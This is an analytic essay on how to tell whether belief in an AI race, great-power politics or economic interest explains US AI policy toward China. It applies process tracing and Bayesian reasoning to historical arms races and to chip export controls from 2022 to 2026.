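The road-map idea fails if officials with similar interests but opposite views of AI choose the same policies. Rhetorical coercion would be a poor explanation if politicians could publicly deny that there is a race without suffering politically, or if opponents gave way just as readily in private. If investors became much less hopeful about AGI but kept building and lobbying as before, their interests did not depend on those hopes.

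The Cato Institute's chapter applies a common argument about lobbying to how governments respond to threats. It predicts an expensive and aggressive response when a few groups benefit and everyone pays, and little response when everyone benefits and a few groups pay. The 2022 chip controls fit this prediction poorly, since a few chip makers bore much of the cost. Officials' own beliefs may have influenced that decision more than lobbying did.

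Some of these accounts also imply different orders of events. Snyder would expect the groups that gain from the idea of an AI race to have promoted it before officials believed it. If belief came first and interests only sustained the policy, officials should have acted before there was much of a lobby, and the policy should have continued after their fear faded.

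## What evidence could tell the explanations apart?

The explanations make different predictions about the order of events, what people say in private, what losses they will accept, and what they do after learning that a belief was false. Each column of the table describes a policy with a single cause, so the contrasts are sharper than they would be in practice.

| | Race belief drives the policy | Power politics would produce it anyway | Expected gains explain it |
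|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public talk | Officials speak of a finishing line in both | In private, officials worry about China's strength, with or without a finishing line | In private, officials talk about donors, budgets and votes, and keep the race for the public |
| Timing | Policy changes after officials come to hold the belief | Policy changes after China's power or apparent intentions change | Policy changes after lobbying begins or the likely gains shift |
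| Action against the actor's own interest | Officials and firms accept losses in order to arrive first | Governments accept economic losses for security, while firms resist | Rare, unless the loss buys a larger gain |
| Same interests, different beliefs about AGI | People choose different policies | Governments in the same position act alike, whatever their officials believe | People choose the same policies |
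| Evidence refutes the belief | Policy slows or stops | Policy continues while the rival is strong | Policy continues with a new justification |
| The interest changes | Policy stays much the same | Policy stays much the same | Policy changes too |

Race belief and power politics are the hardest two explanations to tell apart, because we would expect sincere worry about China under either. A Pentagon official's private memo about Chinese missiles would fit both, but a memo warning that reaching superintelligence a year late would leave the US behind for good would fit the race belief much better.

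Private cynicism wouldn't show that the race story had no effect, since rhetorical coercion can work on officials who don't believe it.

### Process tracing

Researchers who want to explain a single decision often use process tracing, because they can't rerun the decision with one cause removed. They follow the decision step by step and look for evidence they would expect under one explanation but not under its rivals.

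Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, describe the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's way of grading these traces. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to survive. A murder suspect who was out of the state on the day of the murder is innocent, but being in the state is only weak evidence of guilt, because many other people were there too. In a "smoking-gun test", finding the suspect with a smoking gun just after the murder is strong evidence of guilt, but not finding one proves little. Bennett and Checkel add that such a clue is weaker evidence where innocent people often have it too, as with a smoking gun at a shooting range.

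If a bank camera films every robber's face, the footage can show whether a suspect is guilty or innocent. Van Evera calls this a doubly decisive test. Most evidence about politics can neither confirm an explanation nor rule it out, and he calls such evidence straws in the wind.

One hoop test for the race belief is whether officials could have held it before they acted. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay fails this test as an explanation of the 2022 chip controls. An official who had read the essay before a later decision would pass, but so would many others in Washington, so passing would be weak evidence that the belief drove the decision. A smoking gun might be a private memo recommending a policy that would hurt the president's donors, on the sole ground that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others. Officials rarely write such memos, so the lack of one would be only weak evidence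 against the belief as a cause.

Jacobs (2013), in *Process-tracing the Effects of Ideas*, explains why beliefs are especially hard to study through process tracing. A researcher has to show that officials held an idea and used it in making the decision, but most of that happens inside their heads. The researcher must also show that the idea came from somewhere other than the facts of the situation. If China really were close to AGI and officials noticed, Jacobs would not count their belief as the underlying cause, because anyone in their place would have believed the same. A constructivist therefore needs evidence of where the race belief came from and that it influenced decisions.

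Beliefs and interests also tend to align, because voters and donors try to choose politicians who already agree with them, and politicians choose advisers the same way. An administration that depends on technology investors will probably appoint people who sincerely share the investors' views. When those advisers do what the investors want, observers can't tell from their actions whether they acted from conviction or obligation.

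### What people say in private, and what they leave out

Private records are valuable because officials have less reason to speak for effect in them. Jacobs's main example is Yuen Foong Khong's study of American decisions about the Vietnam War. In letters and minutes of closed meetings, officials repeatedly reasoned from the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and from the Korean War. Khong also predicted that they would discount information that didn't fit these comparisons. Someone using history only to win an argument would have less reason to do that.

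Arguments that nobody makes can be just as revealing. Jacobs studied the German officials who designed the world's first public pension scheme, enacted in 1889. They thought of it as insurance and spent their meetings on the kind of calculations an insurer would make. Political misuse wiped out the scheme's fund within 30 years, but none of the officials had raised the danger that a later government might spend it on something else. Even opponents of the fund didn't mention this danger, though it would have helped their case.

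A similar silence could show that the race belief had shaped a debate. If opponents of a crash programme to build AGI argued that it was too expensive or would fail, but never that the winner's lead might last only a few months, that would suggest both sides had assumed the lead would last. If the opponents did raise that point and lost, officials at least knew of another way to see the contest.

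Jacobs warns that a belief's absence from the records counts as evidence only if the records are fairly complete and the people in the room had a reason to mention it. Officials may also leave a belief unstated because everyone present already shares it, so a search of the minutes for the word "race" could miss the belief where it was strongest.

### People with the same interests

In *Showing Ideas as Causes*, Parsons (2002) proposed measuring how much ideas matter by comparing people who face the same pressures, since critics can otherwise always say that a researcher has underestimated those pressures. Take two French diplomats in 1950 who have similar backgrounds and party sympathies and work in the same office of the foreign ministry. If one wants a federation with West Germany that has authority over national governments and the other wants an informal partnership with Britain, their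 circumstances can't explain the difference.

A disagreement within one office would prove little, but Parsons argues that the same disagreement ran through French parties, ministries and economic groups in the 1950s and lasted until the government had decided. French interests therefore did not dictate a single policy. French leaders insisted on the strong institutions that grew into the European Union, and most of the other governments conceded, although they preferred looser cooperation. The difference between those institutions and the looser arrangements that other French politicians wanted is a measure of how much the leaders' ideas affected the outcome.

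Leaders were able to act on their own ideas partly because opinion was so divided. Something similar could happen with AI if, for example, a legislature had three equal groups choosing among three options: a crash programme for AGI, wider use of existing AI, and a treaty with China.

- One group ranks them crash programme, wider use, treaty.
- Another ranks them wider use, treaty, crash programme.
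- The last ranks them treaty, crash programme, wider use.

The crash programme beats wider use by two groups to one, wider use beats the treaty, and the treaty beats the crash programme. Each option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the leader who sets the order believes in the race, that belief may determine the policy even though most members would have preferred something else.

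Jacobs describes a comparable case from Andrew Bennett's research on Soviet and Russian interventions. The Russian army as a whole stood to gain money and influence from a larger role. Yet officers who had served in the failed war in Afghanistan were among the military's fiercest opponents of the war in Chechnya. They shared the army's interest but had learned different lessons about what force could achieve.

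A researcher could compare two export officials who have the same rank and the same prospects of a job in industry, but different beliefs about AGI. If the one who expected AGI soon wanted tight chip controls and the other did not, the belief would probably explain the difference between them. The researcher would still have to show that the official's view affected the final rule. Nvidia and Anthropic do not provide this kind of comparison, because their business interests differ along with their beliefs.

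The method can also miss a belief's influence. Parsons points out that colleagues who argue may still share a consensus built on other ideas. If every official in an office believes in the race, comparing them will not reveal the belief's effects.

### Timing and the details of a policy

Convictions usually change more slowly than the interests around them, which can change in a year. Jacobs cites Judith Goldstein's history of American trade policy, in which Congress and presidents kept cutting tariffs after the Second World War even as the country's trade position worsened and industries lobbied for protection. If a politician's talk of an AI race rises and falls with a particular donor's needs, it is more likely to be an excuse.

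But a sensible belief should also change when the evidence does. British officials kept believing in Keynesian economics through much of the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, then abandoned it after failures the theory could not explain. Researchers need to decide beforehand what would count as such a failure for the belief in an AI race. Otherwise, they can treat both keeping the belief and abandoning it as signs of sincerity.

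The order of events within a single decision can also help. In Britain in the 1920s, ministers designed a state pension backed by a fund, although paying pensions straight out of taxes would have been more popular. A committee of civil servants rejected the fund because they did not trust politicians to leave the money alone, and the idea never came back. The people who removed the option had the least to gain from voters, so Jacobs thinks electoral interest explains the outcome poorly. But officials can anticipate what their superiors want and drop an option before anyone asks them to. This would also complicate any study of why the drafters of Trump's 2026 order ruled out licensing.

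Researchers can also follow people whose beliefs they know from earlier work. For example, economists who supported Keynes entered the American government quickly in the 1930s, but their influence there was never secure. In Britain, the Treasury kept them out until the Second World War, after which their ideas dominated policy for 30 years. If AI policy changed each time believers in imminent AGI joined or left an agency, that would be evidence that belief in a race drives policy. But a president might have appointed them to lend authority to a policy already chosen for other reasons.

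The details of a policy can be evidence of its purpose. Alastair Iain Johnston, whose study Jacobs summarises, asked why China became more cooperative on arms control. Many Chinese officials had met Western experts, but Johnston concluded that any ideas they picked up were not responsible, because China mostly joined agreements that barely limited its armed forces and stayed out of more restrictive ones.

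The chip controls of October 2022 show how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart. Kot records that the Commerce Department gave military reasons, including China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. One analyst thought the economic damage to China was far out of proportion to those concerns. Such broad controls would suit a government that wanted to keep all Chinese developers from reaching AGI, but also one that feared only weapons and could no longer tell which Chinese buyers were supplying the army.

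### How far should one piece of evidence move us?

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these clues. In the form that Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend, it compares two explanations:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true ÷ its probability if the second is true)

Suppose a researcher thinks the race belief and donors' interests are equally likely to have driven a new export rule, so the odds are 1 to 1. The researcher then finds private memos in the archives in which officials recommend the rule even though it will hurt the governing party's donors. Using invented numbers for illustration, say the chance of finding such memos is 0.6 if belief drove the rule and 0.2 if donors' interests did. The memos are three times as likely if belief drove the rule, so the odds become 3 to 1 in favour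 of belief, or a probability of 75%.

The researcher also finds a public speech about beating China. An official would probably give that speech under either explanation, say with a probability of 0.9. Dividing 0.9 by 0.9 gives 1, so the odds remain 3 to 1, and fifty more such speeches would not change them.

A colleague who started out thinking interest four times as likely as belief would now put the odds of belief to interest at 3 to 4, a 43% probability that belief was the cause. The two would still disagree, but both should think belief a more likely cause than they did before seeing the memos.

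Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The memos' factor of 3 comes to about 4.8 decibels. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 decibels for decisive evidence, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. Starting from even odds, it would take seven independent pieces of evidence as strong as the memos to reach that level. Fairfield and Charman object to an earlier example that treated a ratio of 4 as a smoking gun, because it amounts to only 6 decibels.

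The finds do need to be independent. Someone who has written one such memo is likely to write another, whatever the motive. If a second memo, given the first, has a probability of 0.9 under the belief explanation and 0.75 under the interest explanation, it multiplies the odds in favor of belief by only 1.2, from 3:1 to 3.6:1. Counting it as an independent find would have raised them to 9:1.

Leaving out an explanation can distort the result more than getting a number slightly wrong. A realist would also expect governments to hurt donors for security. If we give power politics the same 0.6 as the race belief and start each of the three explanations at one third, the memos bring race belief and power politics to about 43% each and interest to 14%. Evidence of harm to donors therefore counts against the interest explanation but doesn't distinguish the other two. Only what the memos say about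 China and a finishing line could do that.

The hypotheses should include mixed motives. Fairfield and Charman suggest a range, from mainly one motive, through roughly equal shares, to mainly the other. They admit that any numbers researchers assign to this kind of evidence will be somewhat arbitrary. Assigning them can still help two people who disagree see whether they differ about how likely each hypothesis was before seeing the evidence, or about how often self-interested officials write high-minded memos.

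### After the German bomb turned out not to exist

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, began partly as a race with Nazi Germany. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) writes that fear among the American scientists peaked in mid-1942, just as the United States moved from research to production. That June, the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Wellerstein points out that Compton had no intelligence about German work and that the warning served his aim of speeding up his own programme. The warning also seems to have been sincere. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding not to give their bomb programme priority.

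By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that German work on an atomic bomb was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not yet rely on this conclusion. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race to them in the past tense. The Alsos mission followed the Allied armies to investigate German research. In late November its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Searches in the spring of 1945 confirmed this.

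The project carried on. It tested a bomb in July 1945, after Germany had surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

If fear of a German bomb had been the only reason for continuing, the work should have slowed or stopped by the spring of 1945. But the fear could still have caused the 1942 decision to start production, rather than served as an excuse for it, and later given way to other reasons.

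One new reason to continue the project was the war with Japan. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that planning to use the bomb on Japan would change the project's emphasis. The Soviet Union may have been another reason. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If Groves meant it, power politics explains well why the project continued. But Rotblat's recollection only became public in 1985, and Wellerstein finds it plausible but a little "too perfect".

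Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team, had joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, the only scientist to go. By his account, some of the others who had joined mainly because of Germany stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. He thought most scientists at the laboratory had no moral qualms.

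Rotblat seems to be the sort of evidence Parsons wants, because he did the same work as his colleagues but acted on a different idea of its purpose, but his circumstances were also different. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British eased Rotblat out. Groves was alarmed that French scientists on the project wanted to go home to a Communist colleague, and removing non-British members, including Rotblat, would have simplified matters for the head of the British team. Rotblat's wife was also trapped in Poland. Wellerstein does not doubt Rotblat's convictions, but they may not fully explain his departure.

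### The missile gap

In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. In June 1961, American intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. On 21 September, a new national intelligence estimate that drew on satellite photographs lowered the number to 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had. Analysts expected no great increase in the following months.

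The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The first became operational in October 1962, and the force reached its full size in 1967.

The figures fit an explanation based on interests. The Air Force wanted many more missiles than it got, and factories and bases had allies in Congress. The journalist David Halberstam reported in *The Best and the Brightest* (1972) that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, privately agreed with White House aides that a smaller force would do as well, but told Kennedy that 950 was the lowest number he could take to Congress without a political disaster. If Halberstam's account is accurate, fear of a Congress that had spent years hearing about the missile gap could have influenced both men even if neither believed the gap existed.

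McNamara gave a security reason in a September 1967 speech, saying that in 1961 the United States could not know how many missiles the Soviet Union would go on to build, so it had insured itself against a large build-up. With better information, he said, it would have built a smaller force. This is close to the realist argument about uncertainty. The September 1961 estimate had corrected a belief about the Soviet force at the time, but it did not settle how large that force would be by 1967. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States, though the American build-up may have been one cause. McNamara was also defending his own record in public.

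The belief in a gap may still have had some effect. The United States began developing Minuteman in 1958, at the height of public alarm about Soviet rockets. We know how many missiles it built after the gap disappeared, but not how many it would have built if the September estimate had confirmed the gap. It might have built 2,000. If a programme continues after a belief is abandoned, at least part of it did not depend on that belief, but the belief could still have affected its size.

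This test would be even harder to apply to AI, because the race belief has several parts. An AI equivalent of the Alsos mission might find that China had no programme to build superintelligence, but that wouldn't settle whether China could start one or whether the first country to build it would dominate the others. If competitors kept copying American breakthroughs within months, a lasting lead would seem less likely, but some people would still expect the next breakthrough to be different. A fair test needs officials who accept that the belief was wrong and, ideally, an earlier record of what they said they would do in that case.

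### Why the evidence will stay incomplete

Most of what we know about Groves's doubts comes from papers that were secret at the time. American rules generally call for declassifying records after 25 years, with many exceptions, so the files on the 2022 chip controls may not become public before the late 2040s, and Chinese records may never become public. Other evidence was never written down, since a phone call to the president may survive only in the memories of the people on it.

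Even if governments opened their files, the records could still misstate officials' motives. Jacobs notes that officials in closed meetings may be trying to win over colleagues, and that the people who keep or release records can leave out embarrassing motives. Memoirs and interviews have the same weakness, so Fairfield and Charman treat what a source says as evidence only that the source said it. A former adviser who claims to have acted from fear of China may be telling the truth, but would probably make the same claim after acting for donors.

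There are also few cases. The United States and China are the only two countries in this contest, and they respond to each other, so their decisions are not independent. Older arms races add examples, but they are imperfect comparisons because private companies did not lead the work on the atomic bomb, for instance. Researchers can also bias the result by choosing which decisions to study. The race belief is likely to show up in a congressional commission that calls for a Manhattan Project, and someone who studied only such cases would overestimate the belief's influence. Jacobs suggests looking for decisions where material interests strongly favored the same choice as the belief, because clear traces of belief would be more convincing there.

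Researchers can run surveys without waiting for archives to open, and experiments can vary how the race is described to people while holding everything else constant. But both methods measure what people say rather than what they do. Someone who tells a researcher that the United States must beat China whatever the consequences doesn't have to defend a budget, keep a donor happy or worry about how China will respond. Officials who answer anonymously may be more candid, but in office they act with colleagues, lawyers and superiors who can overrule them, and they may choose differently when the stakes are real.

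## What do American decisions show?

Some of these tests can be applied to five decisions that Washington faced between 2022 and 2026, because the people making them did have to consider donors, budgets and China's response. The government's files are still closed, but several of the officials behind the first decision have since described it at length.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave its reasons in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It said China used such chips to build advanced weapons, make faster military decisions and abuse human rights. One official added that China wanted to lead the world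 in AI by 2030, but the document did not mention AGI.

American companies expected to lose sales. In August, when the government told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell China its two best AI chips, Nvidia warned investors that about $400 million in sales was at risk in a single quarter, according to S&P Global. Lam Research, which makes chip-making equipment, thought the October rules could cost it up to $2.5 billion in 2023, the South China Morning Post reported. The AI boom soon made up for this. The industry's revenue kept hitting records, and the controls only seemed to start hurting equipment makers in early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). But ChatGPT came out the month after the controls, so the officials who approved them could not have counted on a boom to cover the losses.

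Lobbying is a poor explanation for the controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the controls caught Nvidia off guard and that alarmed companies called the White House afterwards. American AI developers stood to gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but they were still small businesses in 2022, and nobody in that account remembers them asking for the controls.

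The people who did want chip controls had come from research. According to Transformer, WIRED traced the key work to a few officials whose careers had overlapped. Jason Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford and then led the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan had written there about controlling the supply of chips, and both went to work in Biden's White House in 2021.

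Buchanan says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he was convinced by a 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which showed mathematically how AI improves as developers use more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3 then seemed to confirm it. That summer he argued in Foreign Affairs that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power. His belief was on record two years before the controls, so it passes the hoop test that Aschenbrenner's essay fails.

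The nearest thing to conclusive evidence is an acknowledgement by Tarun Chhabra, one of the main designers of the export controls, that the public reasons for them were incomplete. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, he said that the development of language models had been "a big focus" in 2022. The use of chips in nuclear modelling and weapons design was "the easiest thing for people to understand". He said that use was real, but not on a scale that export controls would much affect. His interviewer guessed that perhaps 0.5% to 2% of the chips went directly to such work.

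By then, however, Chhabra worked for Anthropic, which wants tight controls, and he may have wanted to believe that he had foreseen the AI boom. Buchanan, who shared Chhabra's enthusiasm, says the public reasons were "completely true" and that the controls made sense without any assumptions about AGI, though he does not claim to have had none. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that Biden's team was laying a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office.

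Their superiors describe a more ordinary motive. Alan Estevez, who ran the export control office, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that the army should never have to fight fair, and compared giving China the best chips to explaining how American radar works. He saw the policy as a continuation of Trump's first term. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that the original idea was to avoid handing a serious competitor something it could use against the United States. Language models later changed the calculation. Sullivan thought AGI within a few years was possible enough to plan for, but admitted he had a hard time with ideas like self-improving AI.

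The staff's beliefs probably mattered more to the controls on AI chips than to the controls on chip-making machines. Before Biden took office, his team had instructions to work on limiting China's access to the machines. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced ones, so another president might well have continued in that direction. The restrictions on AI chips extended the plan, and officials who thought of chips mainly as parts for missiles would have had less reason to add them in 2022, when few people in government cared about AI.

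A government that feared only missiles would have had less reason to ban all the chips, but it might still have done so. Sullivan, like Kot, says that nobody could reliably separate safe Chinese buyers from dangerous ones.

Someone can share Buchanan's belief that more chips make better AI, and better AI a stronger army, without holding the race belief that one country will win for good. The best-known statement of the policy is just as ambiguous. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal might fit a race that one country can win for good, but in the same speech he also called leadership in biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative, and hardly anyone expects a country to win clean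 energy for good. Chhabra later explained that the old standard dated from after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no great rival. By his account, the standard changed because the United States had a rival again, as a realist would predict.

China's behaviour affected the timing of the export controls. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the Chinese army fired missiles into the waters around the island. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls and made them more urgent. But Biden had approved them months earlier, so the missile fire cannot have been the reason for them.

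### What Biden's officials said in private

Biden told his staff to be "surgical" about the controls, but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly. In January 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that all its background conversations with his senior officials had come back to China. The officials also worried about other effects of AI, such as misinformation and lost jobs, but in private they "basically said" that nothing mattered except China.

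These conversations suggest that China was probably not just a public excuse. They are less useful for distinguishing belief in a race from power politics, because none of the remarks, as reported, mentions a finishing line. The reporters themselves expected no single winner, because both countries would have very advanced AI and would soon match each other's breakthroughs. In the same column, Sullivan spoke of an arms race that one side would win and also urged Trump to work with Xi on a global framework for AI.

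Talk of AGI spread in the administration after ChatGPT. Transformer reports that officials took up the ideas that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would dominate. The administration also tightened export controls. In October 2023 it banned sales to China of the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had designed to fit just under the 2022 limits. In December 2024 it restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need, and in January 2025 it issued the "diffusion rule", which set conditions on sales of AI chips to most of the world.

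We would expect this order of events if belief in an AI race drove policy. But each new rule also closed a gap in an older one, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the 2023 changes that way. Once a government had decided to ban the A100, it would also have wanted to stop China from buying the nearly identical A800, even if it had no interest in AGI.

Officials also split according to their jobs. The Commerce Department, which deals with exporters, wanted to let Nvidia keep selling a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the three other agencies involved refused. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand". She may have viewed AI differently from her colleagues, or she may have heard from Nvidia more often.

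### The same race, with chips for sale

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his officials talked about the race at least as much as Biden's had. In April they tightened the controls by requiring licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, but they later loosened them.

In May the administration announced the end of the diffusion rule. In August it let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and AMD a similar chip, if the companies gave the government 15% of the proceeds. On 8 December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which Estevez calls "multiples better than the line that we had drawn". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this official in January. Until then the bureau had presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, and it now promised to judge each application on its merits. The change came with a 25%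 tariff, which, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the government would collect in the United States when Nvidia brought the chips through on their way to China.

Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still negligible in July 2026 (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter that ended in October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

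Profit is the obvious explanation for American approval of chip sales to China. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the January decision followed months of lobbying by Huang. Trump defended sales of the H20 by calling it "an old chip" and "obsolete", and two analysts told The Wire China that this sounded like Nvidia's private talking points. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export control office pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

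The government's share of the money can't have been much of a motive. If the tariff applied to the full price of everything Nvidia sold in that quarter, it raised about $600 million, very little for a government that spends trillions of dollars a year.

But Nvidia had also wanted to sell chips to China in 2022 and 2023 and had failed to prevent export controls, so its interest alone can't explain why policy changed. One possible explanation is that different people were making the decisions. In 2025 Trump dismissed the National Security Council's director for technology and closed the directorate that had helped design Biden's controls. Officials told The Wire China that decisions moved to a few people at the White House and the Commerce Department. Huang could appeal to the president directly, and fewer officials were left to object.

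Trade talks may also explain some American decisions. In May 2025 the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China because Beijing had held back rare earths, a group of metals that many industries need. It lifted the restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. Officials were plainly using the export control to bargain. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan explains the wider change of course in a similar way, saying that Trump moved to calm things down once China "really pushed back hard". A realist could accept that account, since control of scarce metals is a form of power.

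Bargaining explains the H200 sales less well. Trump announced them after a summit with Xi, but if Beijing had bargained for the chips, we would expect it to have wanted them. According to Phenomenal World, Beijing had already told Chinese developers not to buy the H20, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get them "addicted" to American technology. By January, Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 too (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing may still have bargained for the sales if it valued the precedent more than the chips.

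### What counts as winning

The change could also have come from a different belief about the race. In September 2025, Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who thought events had disproved the idea of imminent AGI, described the race as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". For someone who expects AGI soon, selling a chip to China helps a rival, but by Krishnan's definition the sale can help the United States win.

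American officials have invoked an AI race to support opposite policies. Biden's officials wrote the diffusion rule to stay ahead in what they called a race. In May 2025 Sacks wrote that the rule had to go "TO WIN THE AI RACE".

The new definition does not explain the whole reversal. Sacks and Krishnan were advising Trump both when the administration stopped H20 sales in April and when it allowed them again in August. Unless they changed their minds or gained influence in those four months, lobbying and trade talks explain the timing better.

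Doubting AGI isn't enough reason to sell chips to China, either. In another *Behind the Curtain* column from Axios (2025), Sacks expected "the armies of the future" to consist of drones and robots that run on AI. Someone who believes that might still want to keep the chips out of China. To support sales, Sacks also had to believe that China would soon make good chips anyway, so that under a ban Nvidia would only lose customers. He did argue this, and criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export. But Lutnick had told Congress in June that China would make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed, which is an argument for withholding American ones. The two men supported the same sales while making opposite assumptions about China, which is a fairly good sign that the policy did not follow from either assumption.

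Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan, thinks military concerns were never the real reason for the controls. He called the military case "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and said the controls were about economic competition. But Ball joined the government in 2025, so he is a better witness to the loosening of the controls than to the 2022 decision. Estevez, who was in government for that decision, disagrees with him.

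The administration also tightened some controls. In August 2025 it made Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix apply for licences to send equipment to their own Chinese factories. In July 2026 it was considering a ban on the most advanced Chinese models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Such a ban would suit OpenAI and Anthropic as well as people who want the world to use American AI. It would hurt American companies that use Chinese models because they are cheaper and nearly as good.

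### China as a reason not to regulate

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Hardly anyone in Washington can have tried R1 before Trump signed, so this reason came after the decision, though he may have worried about other Chinese models.

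The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the same argument at greater length and discouraged states from regulating AI. Sacks, who had invested in AI companies, signed its introduction along with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Michael Kratsios, a former managing director of Scale AI. Belief and interest would each have led Sacks and Kratsios to this position, so the plan is weak evidence of which mattered.

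The failure in Congress of the ten-year ban on state AI laws is more informative. Legislators were concerned about China, since members of both parties had cheered the chip controls and Republicans had asked for stricter ones. But they seem to have found the argument about China more convincing for restricting China than for freeing American companies from rules. This counts against the idea that mentioning China can get any policy through Washington. It also counts against a simple profit explanation, since the industry didn't get its way on either the chip controls or the ban.

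A dislike of government in general might explain the administration's resistance to AI rules without any reference to China, and its treatment of the export control office supports this. In 2025 the office lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff through resignations and cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency. These were the people who kept advanced chips out of China. The administration later proposed a 59% increase in the office's budget, but a government that put the race before everything else would have kept these experts.

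Trump's motive is harder to infer from the executive order that he postponed in May 2026 and signed in nearly the same form twelve days later. Since he signed it, he cannot have thought that any government review would make the United States lose the race. But either fear of China or a wish to please the companies could explain why the final text shortened the period of early access.

People who describe AI as a race between countries can still want oversight. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent wrote that spring that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any other country set the global standard, and his faction wanted Trump to sign the order. He seems to have thought that the US needed a standard of its own to set the global one. Because he and Sacks agreed about China, their beliefs about China cannot explain why they took opposite sides on the order.

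### The companies ask to slow down

In the autumn of 2026 the companies and the government seemed to switch positions. Altman and Musk had backed the September call for slower development, and Amodei followed it in November with a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The plan would require the most advanced developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, and it would let the government block dangerous training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause and wanted the United States to keep its lead.

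Trump had already rejected the September appeal on the grounds that the United States was ahead of China. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind. Other officials cited China when they refused a moratorium, although Amodei had asked for less than that.

If policy simply followed the wishes of the leading AI companies, their chief executives should have got at least some of what they wanted. The refusal fits both Snyder's account of people who can no longer control their own story and the simpler explanation that the president believed in the race and acted on it.

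Sacks had another explanation for the request. Axios reported that he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. If complying with the rules cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend all of it. A slower pace would also help whoever is already in front. If Sacks is right, the government was siding with one part of the industry against another rather than overriding the whole industry, since chip makers, investors and smaller developers all stood to lose from a slowdown.

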